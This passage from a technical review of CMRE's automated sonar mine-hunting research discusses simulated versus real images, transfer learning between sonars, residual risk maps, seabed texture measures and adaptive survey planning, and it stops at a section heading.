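The networks separated real from simulated spheres on the bare board very well, some of them perfectly. Blanford and Williams suggest that real polyurethane may vibrate or have a rough surface, neither of which the simulation includes. They had also used the loudspeaker's beam pattern at 10 kilohertz for the whole frequency band. When they added the same kind of real background to both sets of spheres, most of the networks separated them less well.

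Blanford and Williams tried five point densities for the background, from 32 to 512 points per metre. The highest is about 8.8 points per wavelength, slightly above the eight that modellers often recommend. Most values of α were still below 0.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. They report that α tended to fall as density increased and take this as a sign of rising fidelity, but by their own definition a lower α means lower fidelity.

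Adding a real sphere to both the real and the simulated backgrounds raised α again. Blanford and Williams conclude that a less exact model may be enough for a more complex scene. The added detail made the simulation's faults harder to detect without making the simulation more accurate.

It is unclear whether those faults matter for mine hunting, because Blanford and Williams did not train a network on simulated images and test it on real ones. They list that as future work. They also point out that simulated images should be good enough for training if a network can't tell them from real ones, but might be good enough even if it can. A network that distinguishes real from simulated speckle could still learn the correct shape of a mine from the simulation.

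Their result suggests one way that training could go wrong. Suppose a laboratory has plenty of real clutter images but none of a new mine, so it simulates all the mine images. The easiest way to separate the two classes may then be to tell simulated images from real ones. A network that did this would perform almost perfectly in training but could miss every real mine. Adding simulated clutter would make this shortcut less useful.

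The images in the experiment also lacked shadows, the most important cue in mine hunting. Blanford and Williams recorded targets and backgrounds separately and added them together, so the spheres cast no shadows on the pellets. They plan to study shadows and more complicated targets later. The experiment provides a careful method for comparing real and simulated images, but it does not yet provide a minimum standard for the centre's simulators.

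### New data and a known seabed

The centre's work in 2025 included its physics-based simulator and SEPIEX25, a data-collection trial with new sonars. According to CMRE, 23 people from outside the centre took part in the trial, representing seven NATO nations.

The centre has not published detection rates from SEPIEX25, and its annual report does not connect the trial with the simulator. If the team ran the simulator for the conditions at the trial site and recorded its predictions before looking at the sonar results, comparing the two would show where the simulator goes wrong. A match achieved by adjusting the simulator afterwards would be much weaker evidence of its accuracy.

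A well-documented test site would make such comparisons easier. In 2021, SERDP-ESTCP funded one at La Spezia, led by Stefano Biagini of the centre, for sonars and other systems that search for unexploded ordnance. The plan was to measure the environment in detail and catalogue every target and piece of clutter, along with images from different sensors. According to SERDP-ESTCP, the centre can fix absolute positions to within a few decimetres and relative positions to within a few centimetres.

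That catalogue would fill many of the gaps in the account of the 2022 trials. Researchers would know how many targets there were, which alarms were false and what the seabed was like. They could also build the same scene in a simulator and compare it with the real one object by object.

It would still be a single site, so a team that returned every year could tune its software to the local seabed and raise its score without improving elsewhere. Shells and bombs also differ from naval mines in size and shape, so good results on them wouldn't guarantee good results on mines.

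The site's current status is uncertain. SERDP-ESTCP expected the project to finish in 2026, but its *Transition to Live Site Demonstrations* lists only sites in Washington State, Hawaii and North Carolina as currently funded test sites. The programme is also moving towards demonstrations in places with real munitions.

### The 2026 Arctic experiments

The centre's largest recent experiments at sea have a different purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X-Arctic* (2026) describes a project to monitor the North Atlantic and the Arctic with networks of uncrewed systems. The centre is the project's technical lead, and the command was increasing its investment in the centre by 18% in 2026 to build partnerships for the project.

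The first tests, held off Iceland in June and July 2026 aboard the research ship *Alliance*, focused on combining different sensors to detect targets on and below the surface. CMRE's *Task Force X-Arctic Calls in Reykjavik* (2026) describes the voyage as the ship's tenth annual Arctic deployment. Parts of the project then went to REPMUS 2026 in Portugal, where, according to The Brussels Times, the organisers assessed how well systems could be integrated at scale.

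A winter experiment in Norway followed. Project leaders told Future Warfare Magazine that the aim was to make systems from different nations work together, and that the tests were "all about increasing surveillance" (*NATO’s Task Force X-Arctic delineates upcoming tests & demonstrations*, 2026). Teige (2026) reported in *NATO’s Drone Network Faces Arctic Winter* on 1 December that the trials were under way and that NATO had released no performance results. A full demonstration is due in summer 2027.

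These experiments can reveal problems with ice, darkness and poor communications that a simulation might leave out. But they are not mine-hunting trials, so a successful surveillance network off Iceland or Norway would not show that MUSCLE's detector and classifier can find mines there.

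## Can a trained classifier be moved to a new sonar or a new target?

A laboratory with a new sonar may have years of labelled images from the old one and almost none from the new one. A navy has the same kind of problem when it looks for a type of mine that no earlier trial included. Williams writes that developers of recognition software often start from scratch in these cases, which wastes the money and effort spent on earlier data. Transfer learning instead starts from a network trained on one task or sensor and trains it further on another.

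### How a network is refined

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. In transfer learning, it starts with the weights of a network that already performs a related task. The developer chooses which layers may change and then trains the network on new examples. After each batch, the software updates every parameter θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η m g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the error on the batch rises as θ increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The switch m is 1 in a layer that may change and 0 in a layer the developer has frozen.

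Developers usually freeze the layers nearest the input first, because the filters there respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners. Williams notes that filters trained to distinguish bird species can also help distinguish dog breeds. By the same reasoning, filters that recognise tyres on the seabed should also help recognise cinder blocks.

Gerg and Williams followed this procedure with VGG, the network already trained on photographs. They kept its convolutional layers, added a new output layer and copied each grey sonar chip into the three colour channels that VGG expects. They froze all the convolutional layers for the first epoch, or round of training, because the output layer started with random weights and its first errors could have caused large, harmful changes to the filters. They then trained every layer at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate for their small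 networks.

Photographs look very different from sonar images. Steiniger, Quinones Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Selection of Pre-training Datasets for Sonar Image Classification* that this difference affects the final classifier's performance. The difference should be smaller for a network already trained on sonar images, and the centre had such networks from its work on mines.

### From mines to munitions

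The centre's first study of transfer learning was *Convolutional neural network transfer learning for underwater object classification* (Williams, 2018). *Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification* (Williams, 2019) applied mine classifiers to unexploded munitions. According to the abstract, the networks could be adapted to the new targets and to sonars with other frequency bands and resolutions. They outperformed networks trained from scratch on the limited munitions data.

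Dugelay and colleagues say the networks in both studies were trained on MUSCLE images. They see "promising opportunities" to transfer the centre's networks to similar sonar systems in NATO countries, but name no navy that had adopted one.

The 2019 abstract gives no scores or numbers of examples, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. It also leaves out how much the sonars' resolutions differed. That difference matters because a filter covers a fixed number of pixels. If each pixel represents 2.5 centimetres of seabed, a filter five pixels wide covers 12.5 centimetres, perhaps the edge of a mine. With 10-centimetre pixels, it covers half a metre, which could be the whole mine.

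The munitions work was part of a larger effort. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence environmental research programmes, estimates that more than 400 underwater sites in the United States, covering more than 10 million acres (about 40,000 square kilometres), may contain munitions. Mine hunters already had labelled sonar data that might help. A first project tested whether networks could use data from mine-hunting operations and from similar sonars to recognise munitions. SERDP-ESTCP reports that both forms of transfer worked on data collected at sea, and considers the proof of concept fully achieved. Its summary doesn't give detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the method works well enough to clear a site.

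The follow-on project was supposed to last four years but ended after one because the principal investigator changed organisations. In that year, it adapted the classification framework to three-dimensional data from two experimental sonars, the Sediment Volume Search Sonar, which supplied large sets of test data, and the Multi-Sensor Towbody, which supplied only modest amounts. SERDP-ESTCP describes the early results as promising for targets both on and under the seabed.

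This extended the network's design, and SERDP-ESTCP doesn't say whether the project reused any trained weights. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights per input channel and a 5 by 5 by 5 filter has 125, so developers can't copy the old filters directly into the new network.

The investigator appears to have been Williams. A biography published with his talk about the same two sonars, *Advanced Sonar-Based Deep Learning for Underwater UXO Remediation*, describes his move from the centre to Pennsylvania State University. SERDP-ESTCP funded another project to resume the work and expected it to finish in 2026.

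### Two sonars and a new shape

Williams published the most detailed study of transfer between sonars in 2023, after his move. He wrote that nobody had yet done an extensive study of transfer learning for sonar. He used two synthetic aperture sonars, which he calls α and β. Both operate above 100 kilohertz and produce images of roughly similar resolution. He doesn't identify either sonar, so the results may not describe MUSCLE.

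The same software formed the images from both sonars, and the same detector, MondrianB, marked the suspicious places. This removed two differences that a navy might face when it buys a sonar from another manufacturer. People then labelled the image chips by eye. If a target was too faint to recognise, they could have labelled it as clutter, so the tests may have left out some of the hardest targets.

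Class A contained targets of three geometric shapes, and class B contained only rectangular cuboids. Williams first trained his 2,169-parameter network to recognise class A targets in data from sonar α, with no cuboids in the training set. Training lasted 100 epochs, each of 1,000 batches of 64 chips.

He then changed the target, the sonar or both. For each change, he compared refining an existing network with training one from scratch. When the sonar changed, he refined a network already trained to recognise cuboids with sonar α.

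| Change | Cuboid examples | Epochs of refinement | Epochs from scratch | Refined network compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboids added as targets | 1,213 | 20 | 100 | About the same |
| Cuboids added as targets | 50 | 0.3 | 1 | Better |
| Cuboids become the only targets | 1,213 | 1 | 20 | About the same |
| New sonar | 1,200 | 50 | 50 | About the same |
| New sonar | 50 | 0.4 | 20 | Much better |

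With over a thousand examples, transfer learning saved training time when the target changed, but the final performance was similar to that of networks trained from scratch. On the new sonar, it didn't shorten the training needed for the best result. With 50 examples, the refined networks did better than those trained from scratch. They still did worse on the new sonar than networks refined with 1,200 examples, so transfer learning only partly made up for the lack of data.

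The test on the new sonar also measured something close to distribution shift. The old network did worse on sonar β's images before refinement than after, and the test images were the same both times, so harder images can't explain the difference. But refinement also narrowed the task from recognising both classes to recognising only cuboids, which may account for part of the improvement.

The results with 50 examples have two further weaknesses. Williams does not describe repeating the test with a different 50, although a lucky selection could matter a great deal in such a small set. He also reports each network at the number of epochs that gave its best AUC, but he describes no separate validation set for choosing that number. If he used the test data to choose it, all the scores are probably somewhat too high. A navy couldn't do the same, because it wouldn't have the correct labels for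 the images it needed to classify.

### Why freezing layers didn't help

Freezing layers leaves fewer parameters to fit to the new examples, which can prevent a network with millions of parameters from memorising a small data set. Williams's network had only 2,169 parameters, so freezing some of them saved little training time and removed flexibility that the network needed.

If all eight convolutional layers are frozen, only the output layer can change, and its five parameters just combine four numbers into a score. If the frozen filters produce the same four numbers for a cuboid and a rock, no change to the output layer can separate them. A large network trained on photographs passes hundreds of features to its final layers, which makes it more likely that some will suit a new target even if the filters stay fixed.

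Williams froze different numbers of layers, from none to all eight, and found that freezing none worked best. He tested this only when adding cuboids with 1,213 examples. His networks refined on 50 examples also had no frozen layers, but he doesn't report testing them with frozen layers. Freezing might help there, because memorisation is a greater risk with 50 examples. His conclusion that tiny networks gain nothing from freezing is therefore well supported only for the larger data set.

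### Why old training helps most when examples are few

A network trained from scratch must learn from the new examples what shadows, edges and ordinary clutter look like, as well as what distinguishes the new target. It has fewer than two parameters per target example when trained on 1,213 cuboid chips, but 43 when trained on 50. With only 50, many parameter settings will fit the training chips, including some that work only because of accidental details in those chips.

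A refined network starts from settings that already work for similar images, and brief training keeps it close to them. In a simplified model where the error curve is a parabola, t steps of training move a parameter this fraction of the way from its old value to the one that best fits the new examples:

1 − (1 − ηh)^t

The quantity h is large if the error on the new examples depends strongly on that parameter. After 300 steps, a parameter with ηh = 0.01 has moved 95% of the way, and one with ηh = 0.0001 has moved 3%. Training on the new examples therefore mainly changes the parameters that strongly affect the error on them, while the others stay near the values learned from the old data. Williams's training method also adjusts the step size for each parameter, so these percentages don't apply directly to his networks.

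A new network could learn little from the 50 examples in his tests, even with heavy repetition. Because half of each batch consisted of targets, refinement for 0.4 epochs on the new sonar used each cuboid chip about 256 times on average. Training from scratch used each one about 12,800 times, and the resulting network still performed worse.

### Learning the new target on the old sonar first

Sometimes both the target and the sonar are new. Williams tested this by refining the network trained to recognise only class A on sonar α with 50 cuboid examples from sonar β. The network improved, so both changes are possible at once. But the results were better when Williams first refined the network to recognise cuboids on sonar α before moving it to sonar β. The second refinement took 0.4 epochs instead of three.

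A likely reason is that the old sonar supplied many more views of a cuboid. The network had already learned from them how a cuboid's highlight and shadow vary with direction, so it needed the 50 new chips from sonar β only to correct for differences between the sonars. A network trained on those 50 chips alone had to learn both the shape and how the new sonar's images look.

So the two tests differed in data as well as order. One network had 1,213 cuboid chips from sonar α, and the other had none. To test the order itself, Williams would need to give both networks all the same chips and change only the sequence, or mix the chips from both sonars in one round of training. His advice that developers use any images of the new target from the old sonar before changing sonar doesn't depend on the result.

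### What a navy would need

Refinement takes little computing. Williams added cuboids with 50 examples by refining a very small network for 300 batches. Getting the examples is harder, because a navy that has just learned of a new mine may have a drawing or photograph of it but no sonar images.

If the navy knows the mine's shape, it can build a replica, put it on the seabed and survey it. Fifty sonar images from repeated passes over one replica would show only one object on one patch of seabed, perhaps without the mud or damage that a real mine might have. Simulation could supply more views, if the simulated images are realistic enough to train on. Clutter is easier to collect, because a vehicle can survey an area where the navy is confident there are no mines.

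The navy would also need chips to test the refined classifier. If it sets aside only ten of its 50, the measured detection rate will be very imprecise, but setting aside more leaves fewer for training. And if the detector doesn't mark the new mine, refining the classifier won't help.

Refinement can make a network stop recognising its old targets. When Williams defined cuboids as the only targets and labelled class A as clutter, the network took one epoch to "unlearn" the old definition. Williams did this deliberately, but a navy could cause similar damage by accident if it trained only on the new mine. When Williams kept both classes in the training data, the network learned to recognise cuboids without losing performance on class A. In the test with 50 examples, he left class A out of the refinement and reported results only for cuboids, so that network's performance on the older shapes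 is unknown.

The tests on the new sonar have a similar gap. Williams had no class A examples from sonar β, so he couldn't check whether a network refined on cuboids would also recognise the other shapes with that sonar. If refinement on one common dummy mine also restored performance on the rest, a navy with a new sonar could save a lot of work by not having to lay every type again.

The two sonars were also fairly similar. Williams leaves open how similar the images must be, and asks whether a network could move between side-scan and synthetic aperture sonar. The 2019 abstract reports success across different resolutions, but without the figures we can't tell how large a difference there can be before transfer fails.

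### A new seabed has not had its own test

Williams's 2023 study changed the target and the sonar but did not test a new seabed separately. He doesn't say where the two sonars recorded their images, so the seabed may also have changed between sonar α and sonar β. The 2019 abstract and SERDP-ESTCP's summary also describe transfer to new sonars and targets, and Dugelay and colleagues credit the 2018 and 2019 studies with transfer to other sonars.

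To test the effect of the seabed alone, researchers would keep the sonar, processing and target types the same. They would train a network on data from several sites, refine it with a few labelled chips from another site, and test it on different objects there. Comparing the refined network with the original would show how much refinement helped, and comparing it with a network trained from scratch on the new chips would show whether the old data were still useful.

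During a real search, the vehicle could collect thousands of clutter chips from the new seabed but might have no confirmed mines from it. Training on the new clutter and old images of mines would be risky, because the network could learn to tell the two sites apart instead of telling mines from clutter. It would then tend to label everything on the new seabed as harmless, including any mines. Williams avoided this problem when he changed sonars, because both the targets and the clutter in the refinement data came from sonar β.

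## How can a vehicle estimate where its classifier will miss mines?

During a search, MUSCLE has no confirmed mines from the seabed it is crossing, so nobody can count how many it is missing. But its sonar images show whether conditions resemble those in which the software found or missed targets on earlier surveys. Through-the-sensor estimation uses this comparison to estimate current performance, without separate measurements such as sediment samples. Bart Gips developed the centre's version with Williams and other colleagues. It produces a residual risk map, with a miss probability for each cell of the seabed.

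The map doesn't show how likely a cell was to hold a mine before the survey. Suppose that chance was 1%, and the software reports nothing in the cell. With a miss probability of 0.42, the chance of a mine falls only to about 0.4%, and with a miss probability of 0.12, it falls to about 0.1%.

### Range, correlation and texture

Dugelay and colleagues estimate the probability of detection using distance from the sonar, the correlation between pings and the texture of the image. Yordanova and Gips (2020), in *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, used these estimates to plan MUSCLE's surveys off Tellaro, Italy, in September 2019. The estimated probability peaked at a range of about 70 metres and fell at shorter and longer ranges. Yordanova and Gips averaged over the other conditions in the images from the previous track to get a curve that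 depended only on range, and updated the curve after every track.

Correlation between pings measures image quality. As the vehicle moves forward, some of its receivers record almost the same echoes on two successive pings. If the shared echo has power S and each recording also contains its own noise of power N, the correlation is

ρ = S/(S + N)

An echo ten times as strong as the noise gives a correlation of 0.91, and an echo only as strong as the noise gives 0.5. If the same noise fills the shadows, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a shadow contrast of 2, the minimum that Cook and Brown suggested as a starting point. Errors in the vehicle's estimated motion also reduce the correlation.

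Texture indicates the type of seabed below the vehicle. In Williams's large test of an earlier detector, seabed conditions and image quality had the largest effect on detection, which supports including both texture and image quality in the estimate. The effects may be larger or smaller for the current software.

### From reference targets to a miss probability

To turn these measurements into a probability, the centre needs reference data, meaning recorded targets in known positions. For each one, the data include the conditions x and whether the software found the target. The model is a formula m(x, θ) for the probability of a miss, and its parameters θ are unknown. Bayes' rule gives the plausibility of each set of parameters after the model has taken the reference data into account:

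p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Π over found targets of [1 − m(x, θ)] × Π over missed targets of m(x, θ)

For a cell with conditions x, the software then calculates the mean E and standard deviation σ of the miss probability over all plausible parameters. A large σ means the reference data leave the miss probability uncertain.

Dugelay and colleagues don't publish the formula for m, but an invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the only condition is the type of seabed, and every miss probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior). If the software missed k of n reference targets on one type of seabed, then

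E = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

σ² = E(1 − E)/(n + 3)

| Reference data (invented) | E | σ | E + σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sand, 45 of 50 targets found | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Sand ripples, 6 of 10 found | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Sand ripples, 60 of 100 found | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| No reference targets | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The last column is calculated from unrounded values. It follows the centre's practice of adding one standard deviation to the estimate, which raises the figure more for seabeds with less evidence. With ten times as many reference targets on ripples, the figure would fall from 0.55 to 0.45 even if the software detected the same proportion of them.

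When MUSCLE covers a cell more than once, Yordanova and Gips multiply the miss probabilities. Two passes over the ripples in the second row would give 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.17. That is slightly optimistic even if the passes are independent, because the true miss probability might be well above 0.42 on both passes. Averaging the squared miss probability over all plausible values gives 0.19.

Dugelay and colleagues write that the method works with any sonar and any recognition software for which there are reference data. If the centre installs a new classifier, it must run it on the recorded targets, because the old classifier's hits and misses no longer apply.

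### The map from the 2018 Spanish exercise

In the centre's map from ESPMINEX18, the sand ripples appear as red and orange "veins". Solid red areas are cells the vehicle never covered, and a green strip on the left is a stretch it covered twice, where the risk is lower.

Older planning tools summarise a whole area in one number. If nine-tenths of an area had a miss probability of 0.12 and the rest had 0.42, the average would be 0.15. A commander who saw only that average wouldn't know that one part was more than three times as risky as the rest, or where it was.

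But a single colour for E + σ doesn't show how much of the value comes from E and how much from σ. In the example above, rippled cells with few reference targets come out at 0.55, and a seabed where the software reliably misses 55% of mines would have the same colour. The vehicle may need to survey that seabed from another direction, while the rippled cells may only need more reference data.

The bands agree with what sonar physics predicts for ripples, but Dugelay and colleagues don't compare them with hits and misses on known targets. The map therefore illustrates the method without testing whether its numbers are accurate.

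They also propose combining maps from several vehicles and giving more weight to less uncertain estimates. This works if each vehicle's σ is realistic, but a vehicle whose model is confident and wrong would receive too much weight.

### Measuring texture with lacunarity

Many methods describe a seabed by sorting it into named types such as sand, mud and rock. Williams objected in 2015 that the developer then has to list every type in advance, which is a serious weakness for a vehicle that is going somewhere new. He proposed measuring lacunarity instead, a single number for how much the pixels in a patch vary:

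L = variance of the pixel values / (mean of the pixel values)²

Williams calculated L over two-metre by two-metre patches. A vehicle can do this in real time by using integral images, a shortcut that the centre's detectors also use. Doubling every pixel value leaves L unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on the sonar's overall gain.

If the pixel values are echo amplitudes, a patch of plain speckle has a lacunarity of about 0.27. If half the patch is on average three times as bright as the other half, the value rises to 0.59.

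Williams used simple lacunarity cut-offs to divide an image into zones. Values up to 0.3 meant shadow or poor image quality, 0.3 to 0.8 meant flat seabed, 0.8 to 1.2 meant posidonia (a seagrass), and anything higher meant rocks. In one of his two examples, sand ripples fell into the same zone as the seagrass. Lacunarity can't capture the direction of ripples because it depends only on the mean and variance of the pixels in a patch, not on their arrangement. The difference matters to a mine hunter because a new viewing angle may remove ripple shadows but not seagrass.

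Low lacunarity can be ambiguous too. Williams compared images of flat seabed from nine sea experiments between 2008 and 2014, one from each. The image from near Riga, where he expected mud, had very low lacunarity. Poor image quality also produces low lacunarity, so this measure alone may not distinguish soft mud from a noisy image.

Williams had no sediment samples from these places and no large set of labelled images, so he did not report accuracy. He called his evidence "anecdotal". In Belgium, Tellez and Papili (2017) took up the idea in *Sea-floor characterization related to object-detection performance of sonar systems*, using lacunarity maps to predict how the seabed would affect detection with three synthetic aperture sonars. They chose a test area whose physical characteristics had long been stable. A stable area makes it easier to compare sonars, but using one does not test the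 prediction on an unfamiliar seabed.

### Gaussian-process classification

Pailhas and colleagues cite a newer method by Gips for the seabed maps that MUSCLE produced during the 2022 trials. The method classifies texture with a Gaussian process, but they give no accuracy for it.

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that patches with similar texture measurements probably belong to the same class. Its prediction becomes less certain as a patch gets further from the labelled examples. In a common version with one exactly measured example at distance d, the share of the original variance that remains is

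1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. At half of ℓ, 22% of the variance remains. At twice ℓ, 98% remains, so the example says almost nothing about the patch.

This is useful on a new seabed, because an unusual texture should lead to an uncertain answer instead of a confident wrong one. The distance only covers the measurements the developer chose, though, so two seabeds with similar textures will look close together even if mines sink into one and lie on top of the other.

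### Image quality and target shape

In the 2022 trials, modified versions of the centre's classifiers estimated image quality, target type and target orientation. Pailhas and colleagues also planned to demonstrate estimates of seabed complexity.

In a typical network of this kind, all the outputs share the same convolutional filters. Training minimises a weighted sum of their errors:

total error = e(mine) + a × e(quality) + b × e(type) + c × e(orientation)

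The weights a, b and c determine how strongly each extra task affects the filters.

Filtering contacts by the quality estimate removed about a fifth of the false alarms and a small share of the targets. Discarding a random fifth of all contacts would have removed as many false alarms, but also a fifth of the targets, so the quality estimate was informative. Pailhas and colleagues don't compare this filtering with raising the classifier's threshold, which also removes both false alarms and targets.

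If an image is too noisy for a high classifier score to be reliable, a low score is no more reliable. A mine could still be present after the software discards a poor contact, so the residual risk for that cell should rise.

The shape estimates were less reliable. They were right for 64% of the Mantas and 48% of the Rockans, while random guessing among the network's four classes (cylinder, truncated cone, wedge and miscellaneous) would be right 25% of the time. Pailhas and colleagues report that the shape estimate was accurate when the quality estimate was high. An operator could use the shape estimate to decide which contacts to inspect first, but not to rule out a Rockan, because the network got the shape wrong for more than half of them.

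### Thresholds that depend on the seabed

In the United States, Gazagnaire, Cobb and Isaacs (2015) looked for other image measurements that predict how well recognition software will work. *Investigation of measureable parameters that correlate with automatic target recognition performance* relates two measurements to types of seabed texture already labelled in synthetic aperture sonar images. The measurements are image contrast and the shape parameter of the K-distribution, a probability curve that researchers often fit to sonar speckle.

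A smaller shape parameter ν means more very bright pixels. If echo intensities follow a K-distribution exactly, their lacunarity is 1 + 2/ν, so either can be calculated from the other. But lacunarity doesn't assume a K-distribution, which Williams argues real pixels may not follow, especially over seagrass, ripples or mixed sediments.

*Imaging sonar performance estimation* says that most recognition software can't flag invalid data or indicate when people should distrust its results. It proposes estimating performance by fitting past performance to image measurements. With such an estimate, a vehicle could also use a different classifier threshold on each seabed.

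In an invented example, a vehicle surveys one square kilometre of smooth sand, which yields 20 clutter chips, and one square kilometre of rocks, which yields 400. Targets are equally common in both, and the commander can inspect at most ten false alarms. The classifier's scores for targets and clutter follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold that accepts 90% of targets also accepts 5% of clutter.

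| Thresholds | Targets found on sand | Targets found on rocks | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for both | 83% | 83% | 10 |
| Best threshold for each seabed | 97% | 80% | 10 |
| Same two thresholds, seabed types confused | 80% | 97% | 57 |

Separate thresholds for sand and rock raise the average share of targets found from 83% to 88% without adding false alarms. The improvement comes entirely from the sand, where a lower threshold lets in little clutter. Detection on the rocks gets slightly worse. If the software confuses the two seabeds, the commander has almost six times as many false alarms to inspect.

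### When the risk map is wrong

The strongest reason to distrust all these estimates is that, like the classifier, they are based on past surveys. On a new seabed, the classifier and the risk map can therefore be wrong at the same time.

A seabed that looks unlike anything in the reference data should receive a high uncertainty. In the table of invented reference data, a type of seabed with no targets gets a value of 0.79, but only if the software recognises it as new. If the texture measurements group it with flat sand, the map will show 0.16.

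Suppose a bay of soft mud looks like flat sand in the images, and mines sink halfway into it. If the software misses 60% of them, the map still shows 0.16. After two independent passes, the estimated miss probability would be about 0.015, while the true one would be 0.36. The standard deviation would not reveal the error, because it only covers uncertainty about the model's parameters, not the possibility that mines look different from the reference targets on the same kind of texture.

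The surveys off Tellaro show how hard it is to check a map without known targets. The seabed there was benign and uniform, but the map showed fairly high risk. Yordanova and Gips thought "a suboptimally trained model" was the likely cause. If so, the map exaggerated the risk and would send vehicles back to places they had already searched well enough. But the recognition software might also have been worse than they assumed. Three years later, the centre's older detector missed 72% of the targets off Portugal.

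Yordanova and Gips also had to choose the lowest probability of detection at which data would count as good, and they called their choice of 0.05 arbitrary.

The Portuguese trials made it possible to test the map directly, since MUSCLE calculated residual risk on board and the centre knew the positions of enough targets to work out detection rates. If the map was accurate for the detector, the average miss probability at the targets' positions should have been about 0.72. Pailhas and colleagues report that they demonstrated the map, but don't make this comparison.

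The centre could run a broader test on recorded data by fitting the model to all but one of its sea experiments, predicting the risk of a miss at every target in the remaining one, and grouping the targets by predicted risk. If the estimates are accurate, the software should have missed about 40% of the targets with a predicted miss probability of about 0.4. Repeating this for each experiment would show whether the estimates hold at unfamiliar sites. Neither Dugelay and colleagues nor Pailhas and colleagues report a test on a site outside the reference data, so how well the map works on a new seabed remains unknown.

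### Adding simulated targets to real images

A vehicle can rely less on targets from other seabeds if its software inserts simulated targets into images of the seabed it is searching. The centre worked on this idea when it was called the NATO Undersea Research Centre. In *Combining model based and in situ performance prediction*, Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack describe the centre's method as general but relatively demanding to compute.

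Computing has since become faster. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by the company SeeByte for side-scan sonar. The software estimates the height of the seabed from the image, places a 3D model of the target on it, and calculates the target's echo and shadow by tracing the sound's paths. A generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to produce realistic images, then makes the result look more like real images from the sonar.

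The recognition software processes the altered image, and the program records which inserted targets the software finds. After many rounds with targets in random positions, the average result at each location estimates the probability of detection there. Guerneve and colleagues report that processing an image of 1,000 pings takes between half a second and a minute, depending on the accuracy required. If the true probability at one spot is 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 25 independent insertions there and 0.05 after 100.

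In one example, the software found fewer targets among marine growth than on flat seabed, and fewer at long range, where shadows cover more of the image. No one had to label the seabed or find a similar one in a database.

This answers much of the objection about new seabeds, because the test uses the actual background. The estimate's accuracy still depends on the inserted targets being realistic. If the program places every mine on top of the sediment and real ones have sunk into it, the estimate will be too optimistic. Realism is a concern because Blanford and Williams's networks could easily distinguish simulated spheres from real ones in the laboratory. The test also covers only the shapes that someone has modelled.

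Guerneve and colleagues also developed a way to label the terrain. A pretrained network describes each three-metre square of seabed by its texture, and a clustering algorithm groups similar squares. An operator looks at typical squares from each group and names the group, for example "flat" or "marine growth". On six simulated surveys with different seabeds, the groups matched the surveys with a precision of 85%. Most errors came from acoustic artefacts, such as the band of open water in the image.

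Guerneve and colleagues compared all the squares with the surveys those squares came from, so the 85% doesn't measure performance on a seabed that was absent when the groups formed. The standard form of this clustering algorithm also assigns every square to the nearest group, so a seventh kind of seabed would get one of the six existing labels unless the developer adds a rule for rejecting unusual squares. Outside sonar experts found that the labels on real images agreed with those of operators, but the paper gives no figure for that comparison.

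When they ran both methods on surveys with several passes, the apparent difficulty of the terrain depended on the vehicle's heading. They conclude that a full assessment with side-scan sonar needs two passes at right angles, and they suggest recording difficulty separately for each heading. They also suggest predicting difficulty from a depth map, which a downward-looking sonar could collect in one pass. The centre's map has the same limitation over ripples, where a high risk applies to the direction MUSCLE surveyed from and may be much lower from another.

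## What can a vehicle do when conditions are poor?

During a search, a vehicle can collect images that suit the network it already carries, rather than relying on retraining to suit the network to new images. If sand ripples are filling the picture with shadows, MUSCLE can survey from a direction in which they cast fewer, so the images look more like those of smooth sand. It can also survey a doubtful patch again, or pass a contact to another vehicle for a close inspection. These measures take time and battery power, and they don't help if MUSCLE's sonar can't reach the mine.

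### Changing the plan during the survey

The standard survey is a "lawnmower pattern" of parallel tracks, often followed by another set at right angles. The planner has to choose the track spacing before knowing how far the sonar will produce usable images. *AUV-enabled adaptive underwater surveying for optimal data collection* (Williams, 2011) points out that assuming too short a range wastes time on overlapping coverage, while assuming too long a range leaves gaps.

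The centre's adaptive survey changes the plan as the data come in:

1. The vehicle starts with tracks that suit the shape of the search area.
2. After each track, it updates the residual risk map.
3. It checks the new data for sand ripples and estimates which way the ridges run.
4. If there are ripples, it turns its tracks to cross the ridges at right angles, so that the sonar, which points sideways, looks along them.
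5. It continues from step 2 until it has covered the area.

Dugelay and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that replays recorded data from the 2018 Spanish exercise.

Williams's earlier version covers the whole area first and then returns to the rippled parts. After each track, it scores every possible next track t by

U(t) = B(t) − γC(t)

The benefit B counts the strips of seabed the track would cover that still lack good images, giving less weight to ranges at which the sonar has been producing poor images. The cost C is (d/ω − 1)², where d is the distance to the new track and ω is twice the vehicle's turning radius, so C is zero when the vehicle can reach the track with a simple U-turn. The factor γ falls from 1 to about 0.37 as coverage grows, which makes long trips to fill the remaining gaps more acceptable.

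Williams tested the parts of this method on images that MUSCLE recorded off Latvia in 2008. At one site, the vehicle had surveyed the same ripples from five directions. The software found the ripples and their direction in 213 of the 226 images that contained them, and it raised no false alarms in the 300 images without ripples. Ripple shadows covered about 22,900 square metres when the sonar pointed almost straight across the ridges, and 38% less when it pointed within 21 degrees of them. However, images from a survey at 69 degrees to the ridges also showed few shadows, which Williams's theory did not predict.

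He then used the image quality from that site to simulate surveys of a 6.5-square-kilometre area without ripples. A fixed plan with tracks in two directions needed 32 tracks and 81 kilometres of travel, and obtained good images of 95% of the area. The adaptive survey covered all of it with 14 tracks and 61 kilometres. At 1.5 metres per second, the shorter distance would save almost four hours. The fixed plan assumed a range of 150 metres, but good images at the site extended to only about 120 metres on average, so a better initial guess would have reduced the adaptive survey's advantage. At an unfamiliar site, however, the planner may have no basis for one.

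### What the centre has tried live

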